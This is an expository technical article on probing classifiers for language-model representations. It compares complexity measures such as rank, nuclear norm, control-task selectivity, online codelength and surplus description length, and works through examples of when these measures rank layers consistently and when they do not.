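# Do different measures of probe complexity rank neural representations consistently?

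## What is a probe, and how is its complexity measured?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what those vectors encode. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 and 2016 on word embeddings, translation systems and image models. Researchers still use probes routinely. For instance, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains a probe at every block of each language model it studies and compares the blocks by probe accuracy.

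Most users of probes want to compare representations. They ask which layer of a network encodes grammar, or whether one model represents it better than another. To answer, a researcher has to rank the representations, and the ranking depends on the score. Accuracy alone is a poor score, because a powerful probe can do well on almost any representation. Since 2019, researchers have therefore proposed scores that also account for the probe's complexity. They define complexity in quite different ways, so their scores may rank the same representations differently.

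### Tagging words from the layers of a language model

Part-of-speech tagging is the most common test case. The word *fish* is a verb in "They fish near the bridge" and a noun in "The fish was cold." These are two tokens (occurrences) of one word type. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus, uses 45 tags, such as NN for a singular noun and VB for the base form of a verb.

For example, ELMo, a language model from 2018, produces three vectors for each word. The first comes from its embedding layer and depends only on the word itself. The other two come from its contextual layers and also depend on the rest of the sentence. A researcher runs the corpus through ELMo, stores every token's vector at one layer, trains a probe to predict the tag from that vector, and measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. Repeating this for the other two layers gives three accuracies,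 which rank the layers.

The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, a vector with $d$ entries, and $z$ is the tag. The matrix $W$ has $d$ columns and one row for each of the $K$ tags, and $b$ holds $K$ constants. The softmax function turns $K$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more nonlinear hidden layers between $h$ and the scores, so it can pick up patterns that no linear probe can.

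Even if a probe on some layer tags nearly every word correctly, the layer may not encode part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about its input. The probe might identify each word from its vector and memorize a tag for it. Most English words carry the same tag most of the time, so this would give fairly high accuracy even though the layer contributed only the word's identity.

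Removing all limits on the probe makes the problem worse. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that searching for the most accurate probe amounts to ordinary research on part-of-speech tagging, and that the result concerns the sentence more than the representation. But a tightly limited probe can also mislead. A linear probe may miss a property because a network has no particular reason to store it in linear form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still describes high accuracy from a complex probe as ambiguous, because the representation may contain the property in nonlinear form or the probe may compute it from spurious features. The review recommends preferring simple probes, comparing results with those from random representations, and considering description length.

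### Measures that describe a probe

**Parameter count** is the oldest measure and the easiest to compute. With 45 tags and vectors of 1,024 entries, the linear probe has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights and 45 constants. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 1,069,000 weights. Parameter count reflects how much storage a probe needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes in its account of learning theory that if each parameter takes $b$ bits, the description length of a model is proportional to $b$ times the number of parameters. A weight that stays at zero adds as much to the count as any other weight. Researchers still use the measure, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports accuracy on recent open models against the number of probe parameters.

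The **rank** of a linear probe is the number of independent directions that $W$ uses. With 45 tags, the rank cannot exceed 45. To limit it to at most $r$, a researcher writes $W$ as a product $LR$, where $L$ is $K \times r$ and $R$ is $r \times d$, and trains the two factors. The probe then compresses $h$ into $r$ numbers and computes all 45 scores from them. At rank 10, the factors have 10 × (45 + 1,024) = 10,690 weights. For an MLP, Hewitt and Liang use the width of the hidden layer as the nearest equivalent.

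The **nuclear norm** replaces this count with a sum. Any matrix has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which give the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their total:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.01 has rank 3 and nuclear norm 4.01, so the third direction adds 1 to the rank but only 0.01 to the norm. Researchers add $\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$ to the training loss and vary $\lambda$ to get probes of different complexity; Pimentel and colleagues vary it from $2^{-10}$ to 8. The norm depends on the size of the weights, which makes it sensitive to the scale of the representation. If every vector in a layer is multiplied by ten, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which divides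 the norm by ten but leaves the rank and parameter count unchanged.

A different idea is to test directly how much a probe can memorise. For **label-shuffled complexity**, Pimentel and colleagues shuffle the tags across all tokens of the training set, train the probe on the result, and record its accuracy on that same training set:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat z_i = \tilde z_i\}$$

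where $\tilde z_i$ is the shuffled tag of token $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the prediction of the probe, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if they match and zero otherwise. No rule connects the vectors with the shuffled tags, so whatever the probe gets right beyond the frequencies of the tags it has memorised. The procedure works for any kind of classifier. Pimentel and colleagues draw 50 architectures at random for each representation, with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, and train each of them on the real tags and on the shuffled ones. In a further variant they shuffle the words as well, to take away sentence structure that could make memorising easier.

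The result depends on the vectors as well as the probe. At an embedding layer, every token of *fish* has the same vector, so no probe, however large, can assign those tokens different random tags.

Hewitt and Liang's **control task** also uses random labels, in another way. For each word type they draw one tag at random, following the frequencies of the real tags, and give that tag to every token of the type. *Fish* might become a preposition, and it then stays a preposition in every sentence. They measure accuracy on held-out text, where Pimentel and colleagues use the training set. A probe can succeed only if it identifies the word and recalls its arbitrary tag, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of held-out tokens whose type occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Subtraction gives **selectivity**:

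$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that is 95 percent accurate on real tags and 90 percent accurate on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, while one with accuracies of 94 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 24 points. Selectivity penalises only a probe's ability to memorise word types. Belinkov remarks that this approach suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences.

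These measures capture different things. Pimentel and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a model family, meaning everything a given architecture could compute, from that of one learned model with its particular weights. They also distinguish capacity, a hard limit on what the probe can represent, from bias, a soft pressure on what training finds. Capping the rank reduces the family's capacity, whereas penalising the nuclear norm leaves capacity unchanged and pushes training towards small weights. Shuffled labels and control tasks estimate capacity by experiment, under the researcher's choice of optimiser and settings.

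### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) recasts probing as a transmission problem. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the tags. She has to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits she needs is the **description length**, or codelength.

Without a model, Alice needs $n \log_2 K$ bits to encode the tags of $n$ words, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. With 45 tags, this is about 5.5 bits a word. If Alice and Bob share a probe, she can use fewer bits, because an optimal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a tag to which the probe assigned probability $p$. A tag with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. The sum over all words is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already use to train classifiers.

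Bob does not have the probe, however, and Alice must get it to him somehow. In a two-part code she sends the parameters first and the tags afterwards. The **variational code** is a refined version, in which each weight has a probability distribution in place of an exact value:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

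Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$ over the weights $\theta$, and training produces a distribution $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$ and gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The other term is the expected number of bits needed to send the tags. A weight takes almost no bits if nearly any plausible value would predict equally well, and more bits the more precisely it must be set. Voita and Titov choose a prior that favours zeros, so that training also removes neurons the probe does not need. The choice of prior is the weak point because, as Pimentel and colleagues object, one can always "hack" it to favour some probes over others, in ways that match nobody's intuition about complexity.

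The **online code**, also known as the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and cut the data into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block without a model. Both of them now have those tags, so both can train the same probe on them, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They train again on everything sent so far, and go on like this to the end:

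$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks end at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the data, roughly doubling each time up to 50 and 100 percent. The last half of the tags is therefore encoded using a probe trained on the first half. A probe that is still guessing after thousands of examples produces a long code, however good it later becomes. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that such a code does not penalize the model itself. They think this makes it well suited to neural networks, since nobody knows exactly how parameter count relates to effective complexity. The code length does depend on the learning algorithm and, for any single run, on the order of the examples.

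Voita and Titov often report compression, the length of the model-free code divided by the codelength obtained with the probe, which makes tasks with different numbers of labels easier to compare. They also calculate a codelength for the probe itself by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data from the online codelength.

### Sample complexity and surplus

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, start from a graph, the loss-data curve. It shows the expected held-out loss $L(n)$ of a probe against the number $n$ of training examples. They then ask the researcher to fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss at which the task counts as solved. **Epsilon sample complexity** is the smallest amount of data that gets the probe there:

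$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}$$

**Surplus description length** adds up the excess loss on the way:

$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon)$$

Suppose the expected loss is 4 bits after one example, 2 after two, 1 after three and 0.5 from then on, and the tolerance is 1 bit. The sample complexity is 3 examples and the surplus description length is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. A representation with losses of 2, 2 and 1 bits, then 0.5 from then on, also needs 3 examples, but its surplus is 2 bits. Sample complexity counts only the labelled examples needed to reach the tolerance, whereas surplus description length also depends on how far the loss exceeds the tolerance before then.

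Both measures require a choice of tolerance $\varepsilon$. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss, which ensures that the tolerance is attainable in principle. An engineer might take $\varepsilon$ from a product specification. Sample complexity also works with an accuracy target, such as 95 percent. If the data run out before the loss reaches the tolerance, both measures give only a lower bound. Donoway and colleagues propose a variant for finite data, excess description length, which needs no tolerance. It is the online codelength minus $n$ times the final model's test loss.

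### From complexity to a score for representations

Parameter count, rank, norm and memorisation accuracy each measure the complexity of a probe. To rank two layers, a researcher has to combine one of these measures with the probe's performance on each layer, and there are four ways to do this. In an invented example that shows how they differ, linear probes with nuclear norms of 50, 100 and 200 reach 80, 90 and 92 percent accuracy on layer A, and 70, 89 and 96 percent on layer B.

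| Scoring rule | One setting | Better layer | Another setting | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at fixed complexity | Norm at most 100: 90 against 89 | A | Norm at most 200: 92 against 96 | B |
| Complexity at fixed accuracy | 90 percent: norm 100 against 200 | A | 95 percent: A never gets there, B at 200 | B |
| Total of both | 0.1 points off per unit of norm: 80 against 79 | A | 0.05 points off: 85 against 86 | B |
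| Area | Norms from 0 to 200: 65.0 against 62.0 | A | Norms from 0 to 400: 78.5 against 79.0 | B |

The common practice is to compare *accuracy at fixed complexity*. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* trains the same linear probe on each layer and compares the accuracies.

*Complexity at fixed accuracy* is the lowest complexity at which a probe can reach a given standard. Epsilon sample complexity measures this in labelled examples, with the standard set by $\varepsilon$. Surplus description length measures it in bits.

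A *total* combines accuracy and complexity into one score, so it needs a conversion rate between them. The table uses an arbitrary number of accuracy points per unit of norm and gives each layer its best score over the three probes. Codelength measures both in bits, which seems natural, although the prior or the training procedure determines how many bits a given probe requires. Selectivity is also a total, in which one point of control accuracy cancels one point of real accuracy.

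*An area* averages over many levels of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for one representation form its frontier, and the area beneath it is the **Pareto hypervolume**:

$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}} \int_0^{c_{\max}} a^*(c)\, dc$$

where $a^*(c)$ is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most $c$. In the table, accuracy counts as zero below the smallest norm and stays level between one probe and the next. The cap $c_{\max}$ is unavoidable for a measure without an upper limit, since the area would otherwise be infinite. Pimentel and colleagues set it at 400 for the nuclear norm in tagging, and they advise readers to look at the curves alongside the single number.

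A phrase like "ranking by nuclear norm" is incomplete because it specifies the probe measure but not the scoring rule or its setting. In the invented example, the setting alone determines which layer ranks first.

### Reversals, ties and Kendall's tau

Selectivity is measured in points of accuracy and codelength in bits, so their values can't be meaningfully compared. Researchers can still compare how the measures order representations, provided they rank from best to worst on each one. Higher scores are better for selectivity and hypervolume, while lower scores are better for codelength, sample complexity and surplus.

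Two measures rank a set of representations consistently if they put every pair in the same order. A **reversal** is a pair that they put in opposite orders. **Kendall's tau** summarises all the pairs in one number. Among $N$ items there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ of them are in the same order under both measures and $D$ are reversals, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose selectivity ranks four layers A, B, C, D and codelength ranks them A, C, B, D. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If codelength instead ranked them D, A, B, C, three pairs would be reversed and tau would be 0, although only one layer had moved.

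Tau is coarse when few items are ranked. With three layers, as in ELMo, it can take only four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), and two random orders are identical one time in six. For such small sets, naming the pair whose order reverses is more informative.

A **tie** is a pair that one of the measures scores equally. If codelength prefers layer B to layer C and their accuracies are equal, the measures do not conflict, because accuracy does not rank the two layers. In the four-layer example, a tie between B and C under codelength leaves five agreeing pairs and no reversals, so the formula above gives a tau of 0.83. A common correction, tau-b, divides instead by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs under each measure, here $\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, and gives 0.91.

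Two representations rarely tie exactly, but they often differ by less than the noise. A gap of a tenth of a point between two layers may change sign when the researcher retrains the probes from another random seed. Counting such small gaps as reversals would exaggerate the disagreement, so a reversal should count only when both measures separate the pair by more than their own variation. Confidence intervals help if they cover the right source of error. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* resamples the test set to get 95 percent intervals, which capture variation from the choice of test items but not from retraining the probe.

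Researchers rank three kinds of things this way. The first is the **layers** of one network. These layers usually have vectors of the same length, so a probe with a given architecture has the same number of parameters on each layer. Parameter count can therefore differ between layers only if the researcher varies the probe's architecture.

Models produce vectors of different lengths, which changes the size of a linear probe. A linear probe for 45 tags has 13,500 weights on vectors of 300 entries and 34,560 on vectors of 768. A researcher who compares two models must decide whether "the same probe" means the same architecture or the same number of weights.

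**Random baselines** are representations with no learned content, or as little of it as possible. Hewitt and Liang run ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained contextual network. Voita and Titov also keep the embedding layer and replace all the weights above it with random matrices. Pimentel and colleagues assign a random vector to each word type. A control task keeps the representation and randomises the labels instead, and *What are They Thinking?* uses both kinds of check. Nobody knows in advance how two layers of a trained model should rank, but most researchers expect a trained representation to beat a random one and are suspicious of a measure that reverses that order. This expectation needs some care in tagging, because a probe can still identify the word *fish* from a random vector unique to it.

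## Which measures must agree in theory, and which can conflict?

Several of the measures are computed from the same loss-data curve, $L(n)$, which limits how they can disagree. Rank, nuclear norm and memorisation accuracy describe properties of a probe that the curve does not show, so they can order representations differently even when all the curve-based measures agree.

### Slices and areas of the loss-data curve

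Whitney and colleagues describe the existing scores as slices of the curve or areas under it. Held-out loss after training on all $n$ examples is a vertical slice, the height of the curve at $n$. Accuracy is a vertical slice of the matching accuracy curve. Mutual information, which measures how much a representation could reveal about the label in total, corresponds to the height the curve approaches as the number of examples goes to infinity, for a probe flexible enough to learn any relation. Epsilon sample complexity is a horizontal slice at the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and surplus description length is the area under the curve and above the horizontal line at $\varepsilon$.

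Online codelength is the area under the curve up to $n$. When Alice sends label $i+1$, she and Bob both have a probe trained on the first $i$ labels, so the label costs $L(i)$ bits on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{online}}] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L(i)$$

Sending labels in blocks turns the loss curve into a step function, because every label in a block takes as many bits on average as the first. If the loss is falling, the step function lies above the curve and the code is longer.

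Suppose the curve for representation A lies at or below the curve for B at every $n$. Then A's loss at $n$ and the area under its curve are no larger than B's. A meets the tolerance wherever B does, so it needs no more examples. A also never exceeds the tolerance by more than B does, so its surplus is no larger. Held-out loss, codelength, sample complexity and surplus therefore cannot rank B ahead of A for any $n$ or $\varepsilon$, although some may tie. The argument assumes the same probe and training procedure for both representations. It also concerns expected losses, which a single online run may not match.

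This guarantee does not cover accuracy. Loss depends on the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag, while accuracy depends only on whether that tag has the highest probability. A probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.51 on every token is always right but has a loss of 0.97 bits. Another probe that gives it 0.99 on nine tokens out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth has a lower accuracy, 90 percent, but also a lower loss, 0.35 bits.

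The guarantee also doesn't cover selectivity, which subtracts accuracy on a control task from accuracy on the real task, because the control task has its own curve. Layer A can have a lower loss than layer B on real tags at every $n$ but still have lower selectivity, if it makes arbitrary tags much easier to memorise.

### Twenty bits against a noisy label

Whitney and colleagues use a small example to show what can happen when two curves cross. Each input consists of $d$ random bits. The label is the parity of a hidden subset of these bits, meaning it is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw input. The other is a single bit, the correct label flipped with probability $\alpha$. They observe that the noisy label is better on both accuracy and codelength when $n$ is much smaller than $d$, and the raw bits are better on both when $n$ is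 much larger. Setting $d = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ shows what happens in between.

With the noisy label, the best a probe can do is to trust the bit with 90 percent confidence. Each label then costs

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

If the probe knows the noise rate from the start, its loss curve is flat at this height.

On the raw bits, a probe can treat each labelled example as an equation modulo 2 with 20 unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to the hidden subset. If a new example follows from the earlier equations, the probe can compute its label, so sending the label takes zero bits. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, and sending it takes one bit. At most 20 equations can be independent, so the labels take 20 bits in total, however many more Alice sends. A few random examples are redundant, so the probe usually needs slightly more than 20 to identify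 the subset.

| $n$ | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, raw bits | Loss, noisy label | Loss, raw bits | Codelength, noisy label | Codelength, raw bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.469 | 0.999 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 90.0% | 80.5% | 0.469 | 0.390 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| 22 | 90.0% | 94.1% | 0.469 | 0.117 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 30 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 0.469 | 0.000 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 43 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 0.469 | 0.000 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

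Held-out loss starts to favor the raw bits at $n = 20$, accuracy at $n = 22$, and codelength at $n = 43$. With 22 to 42 examples, accuracy and codelength therefore rank the two representations in opposite orders. At $n = 30$, the probe on the raw bits is almost never wrong, but its code is still 6 bits longer than the other representation's because it includes the extra bits from the probe's early guesses. The point where codelength switches also depends on block size. If Alice starts with a single label and doubles the amount of data from one block to the next, codelength doesn't favor the raw bits until about $n = 66$.

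This delay occurs whenever one representation has the lower loss up to some $n$ and the other has it from then on. Codelength favors the second representation only if the dataset is large enough for it to make up the first one's entire lead. Statisticians call this the catch-up phenomenon, after *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008), which demonstrated it with two models of the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the previous character, the other from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The other model predicted better after that, but its total codelength became shorter only after about 310,000 characters.

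The order by sample complexity depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way. At a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label needs one example, the minimum, and the raw bits need 20. At 0.1 bits, the raw bits need 23 examples, and no number of examples is enough for the noisy label. Surplus description length gives the same orders. At the higher tolerance it is 0 bits for the noisy label and 8.6 bits for the raw bits, and at the lower one it is infinite for the noisy label and 16.7 bits for the raw bits.

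Sample complexity and surplus can also disagree if both curves keep falling after they cross. If $\varepsilon$ equals the height of the crossing, the two representations tie on sample complexity, but the one whose curve is lower before the crossing has less surplus, because all of the surplus comes from that part of the curves. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly lower, the other representation has the lower sample complexity but still has more surplus.

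All of this assumes a probe that can solve equations modulo 2. A linear probe can learn the parity only if the hidden subset contains a single bit. Otherwise, no individual bit is correlated with the label, so the expected loss has zero gradient at zero weights. Because the loss is convex in the weights, this point is the minimum, and the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of one half for every input. With linear probes, the noisy label therefore has the lower expected loss at every $n$, so the curves do not cross, and loss, codelength, sample complexity and surplus all agree.

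Crossings are not peculiar to constructed examples, since Whitney and colleagues also found them between layers of ELMo.

### Subtracting the final loss

Researchers sometimes subtract the final loss from the codelength to isolate the part due to the probe. Excess description length does this with test loss. Two other papers use nearly the same quantity, the area between the loss curve and a baseline, to measure how much information a trained model contains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the asymptotic loss as the baseline, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the final loss.

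This subtraction removes the guarantee for curves that do not cross, because each representation now has its own baseline. In the parity example, the noisy label has an excess of 0 bits and the raw bits have an excess of 20 once the probe has solved the equations. A representation that contains nothing about the label also has an excess of 0, since a sensible probe predicts no better at the end than at the beginning. Donoway and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random labels. A low excess can therefore mean that the probe had little left to learn or that it could not learn anything. Poor training also lowers the excess. Donoway and colleagues show that the excess is smaller than the surplus over the best achievable loss by $n$ times the gap between the final test loss and that best loss.

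Voita and Titov instead subtract the training loss of a probe fitted to all the data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference regret and give some theoretical support for treating it as a measure of the model's description length. They prove that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. However, the representation with the larger bound may still have the shorter description, so the bound does not determine how representations rank. The theorem also does not cover many probes. For example, Pimentel and colleagues describe their linear probes as underfitting, because the probes have few features and a lot of data.

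### When the two codes coincide

Voita and Titov describe the variational and online codes as two methods of estimating the same quantity. This holds exactly in an ideal case. Suppose that Alice and Bob predict each label by averaging over all probes, weighted by a prior $\alpha$ and by how well each probe fits the labels so far. By the chain rule of probability, the costs of the individual labels then add up to $-\log_2 p(z_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n})$, where $p$ is the average over the prior. The variational codelength equals

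$$L_{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(z_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}) + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \text{posterior})$$

where the posterior is the exact distribution over weights given all the labels. The last term is zero if training finds the posterior. In that case the two codes have the same length and must put representations in the same order.

Actual probes do not meet these conditions. Voita and Titov's variational code uses a $\beta$ that treats the weights as independent, so it cannot match most posteriors. Their online code uses an ordinary probe with no explicit prior and retrains it only ten times. The gap between such codes can be large. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their online code was six times shorter than their variational one. The two codes would still rank layers identically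 if this ratio were the same for every layer, but the theory does not guarantee that it is.

The prior is another source of disagreement. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) analyses codes in which the sender may adapt the prior to the data, provided that the code length includes the bits needed to send the prior's parameters. Without this rule, a researcher could make the code look shorter by tailoring the prior after seeing the data. The researcher still has to choose how many bits to assign to each setting of the prior.

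### What each measure ignores

Two layers can contain the same information in different coordinates. If $M$ is an invertible matrix and the second layer stores $Mh$ where the first stores $h$, then any linear probe $W$ on the first layer makes the same predictions as $WM^{-1}$ on the second. These two probes have equal rank, because multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves rank unchanged, but their nuclear norms can differ.

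| Measure | Effect of rescaling every vector | Effect of an invertible linear map | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | None | None | The values of the weights |
| Rank | None | None | The size of the weights |
| Nuclear norm | Changes | Usually changes, except for rotations | How the total divides between directions |
| Label-shuffled complexity | Depends on training | Depends on training | The real labels |
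| Control-task accuracy | Depends on training | Depends on training | Memorisation of anything except word types |
| Accuracy at $n$ | Depends on training | Depends on training | Performance with fewer examples |
| Online codelength | Depends on training | Depends on training | Performance beyond $n$ examples |
| Epsilon sample complexity | Depends on training | Depends on training | How far the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ on the way |
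| Surplus description length | Depends on training | Depends on training | All differences below $\varepsilon$ |
| Mutual information | None | None | The cost of learning or computing the relation |

The label "Depends on training" applies to measures that use only the probe's predictions. If training always found the best-fitting linear probe, those predictions would be the same for $h$ and $Mh$, and so would the measures. But researchers train probes using gradient methods with a fixed learning rate, and larger vectors produce larger gradients, so the results can differ. For this reason, Whitney and colleagues normalise each representation in their MNIST experiments to zero mean and unit variance.

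Rescaling alone can reverse a ranking by nuclear norm. In the earlier invented example, layer A leads layer B by 90 to 89 percent when the norm is capped at 100. If layer B's vectors were twice as long, its probes would need norms half as large. Its best probe would then fit under the cap, and B would lead by 96 to 90 percent. The rescaling would not change how the layers compare when probe complexity is measured by rank.

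A stronger correction is whitening, a linear transformation after which every direction has variance one and no two directions are correlated. After whitening, two layers that differ only by an invertible linear map are rotations of each other. Rotation leaves singular values unchanged, so measuring complexity by nuclear norm gives the same result for both layers. The drawback is that whitening enlarges directions in which the layer hardly varies, including any that hold only noise.

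Held-out loss and codelength can rank two training procedures in opposite orders on the same representation. Donoway and colleagues point out that an aggressive learning rate can end at a lower test loss than a cautious one but produce a longer code, because its early predictions are worse. If one procedure suits layer A and another suits layer B, the choice between them may also affect how the layers rank.

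### Families, learned probes, capacity and bias

In the terms of Pimentel and colleagues, parameter count describes a family of probes, because a researcher can compute it before training. Nuclear norm describes a learned probe, because computing it requires specific weights. Rank can describe either, because a researcher can cap it in advance, for example at 10, or train without a cap and count the directions the learned probe uses.

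The difference matters because only families nest. Every probe of rank 10 also belongs to the family with rank at most 20, so raising the cap cannot reduce what the family can represent. But a larger family can yield a learned probe with a smaller norm. For example, if a layer stores every entry of $h$ twice, a linear probe on it has twice as many weights. It can make the same predictions as a probe on $h$ by halving each of that probe's weights and using both copies, which divides every singular value by $\sqrt{2}$. The doubled layer contains no new information, but the probe is more complex by parameter count, simpler by nuclear norm and unchanged in rank.

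More training data can overcome a bias, such as a nuclear-norm penalty, but not a limit on capacity. A probe capped at rank 10 can't use an eleventh direction however much data it is trained on. In Pimentel and colleagues' objective, the loss is a sum over training examples and the penalty is a single term. For a given probe, doubling the dataset therefore roughly doubles the loss but doesn't change the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ permits a more complex probe. They partly avoid this problem by plotting accuracy against the norm of each learned probe rather than against $\lambda$.

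Pimentel and colleagues compare capacity estimates based on random labels with two measures from learning theory. Rademacher complexity measures how well a probe family can fit random labels on real inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead depends on whichever inputs are easiest for the family to label arbitrarily, so it gives no information about a particular layer. Like Rademacher complexity, label-shuffled complexity uses the layer's own vectors.

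### Does a nuclear norm correspond to a prior?

Pimentel and colleagues also try to connect the nuclear norm to description length. In a two-part code with prior density $\alpha$, $m$ weights and precision $\epsilon$ for each weight, the cost of sending the weights is

$$-\log_2 \alpha(W) + m \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The second term is a parameter count multiplied by the number of bits per parameter. The first depends on the weights, and the right prior can turn it into a penalty on almost any norm. Pimentel and colleagues choose

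$$p(W) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert_*^2\right)$$

and state that this is a matrix normal distribution, the form that a Gaussian takes for matrices. Their argument equates $\lVert W\rVert_*^2$ with the trace of $W^\top W$.

The equation is wrong for most matrices. The trace of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared weights, or squared Frobenius norm, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The squared nuclear norm contains additional terms:

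$$\lVert W\rVert_*^2 = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

The extra terms vanish only if the matrix has at most one nonzero singular value (rank zero or one). For singular values of 3, 1 and 0.01, the squared nuclear norm is 16.1 and the trace is 10.0.

The error affects which probe counts as simpler. Suppose one probe has singular values 4 and 0, and another has 2.5 and 2.5. Their squared nuclear norms are 16 and 25, so the first is simpler by the nuclear norm. Their squared Frobenius norms are 16 and 12.5, so the second is simpler under the matrix normal prior. This prior corresponds to ordinary weight decay, which penalises every weight separately and has no particular preference for low rank.

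The broader connection still holds, because the density that Pimentel and colleagues wrote down is a legitimate prior, though not a Gaussian one, and a code can use it. Their experiments do not depend on the mistake, because they penalise and report the nuclear norm directly. But a researcher who relied on the claimed equivalence and replaced the nuclear norm with a Gaussian prior would be using a different measure of complexity and might get a different ranking.

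### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a common language for several of these scores. They let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that an observer is allowed to use, which in probing is the probe family, and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](z)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$$

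The entropy $H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family $\mathcal V$ can reach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest expected loss without the representation. The usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the second minus the first. If the family contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal V}$ equals ordinary mutual information.

The loss-data curve approaches $H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$ if training eventually finds the best probe in the family. In the parity example, the noisy label has 0.531 bits of usable information for both kinds of probe. The raw bits have none for linear probes and one bit for a probe that solves equations modulo 2. Enlarging the family therefore reverses the ranking of the two representations, although it cannot raise the lowest loss on either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable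 Information* (2026) describes highly nonlinear encodings with high total information and low usable information, and the raw bits are an extreme case.

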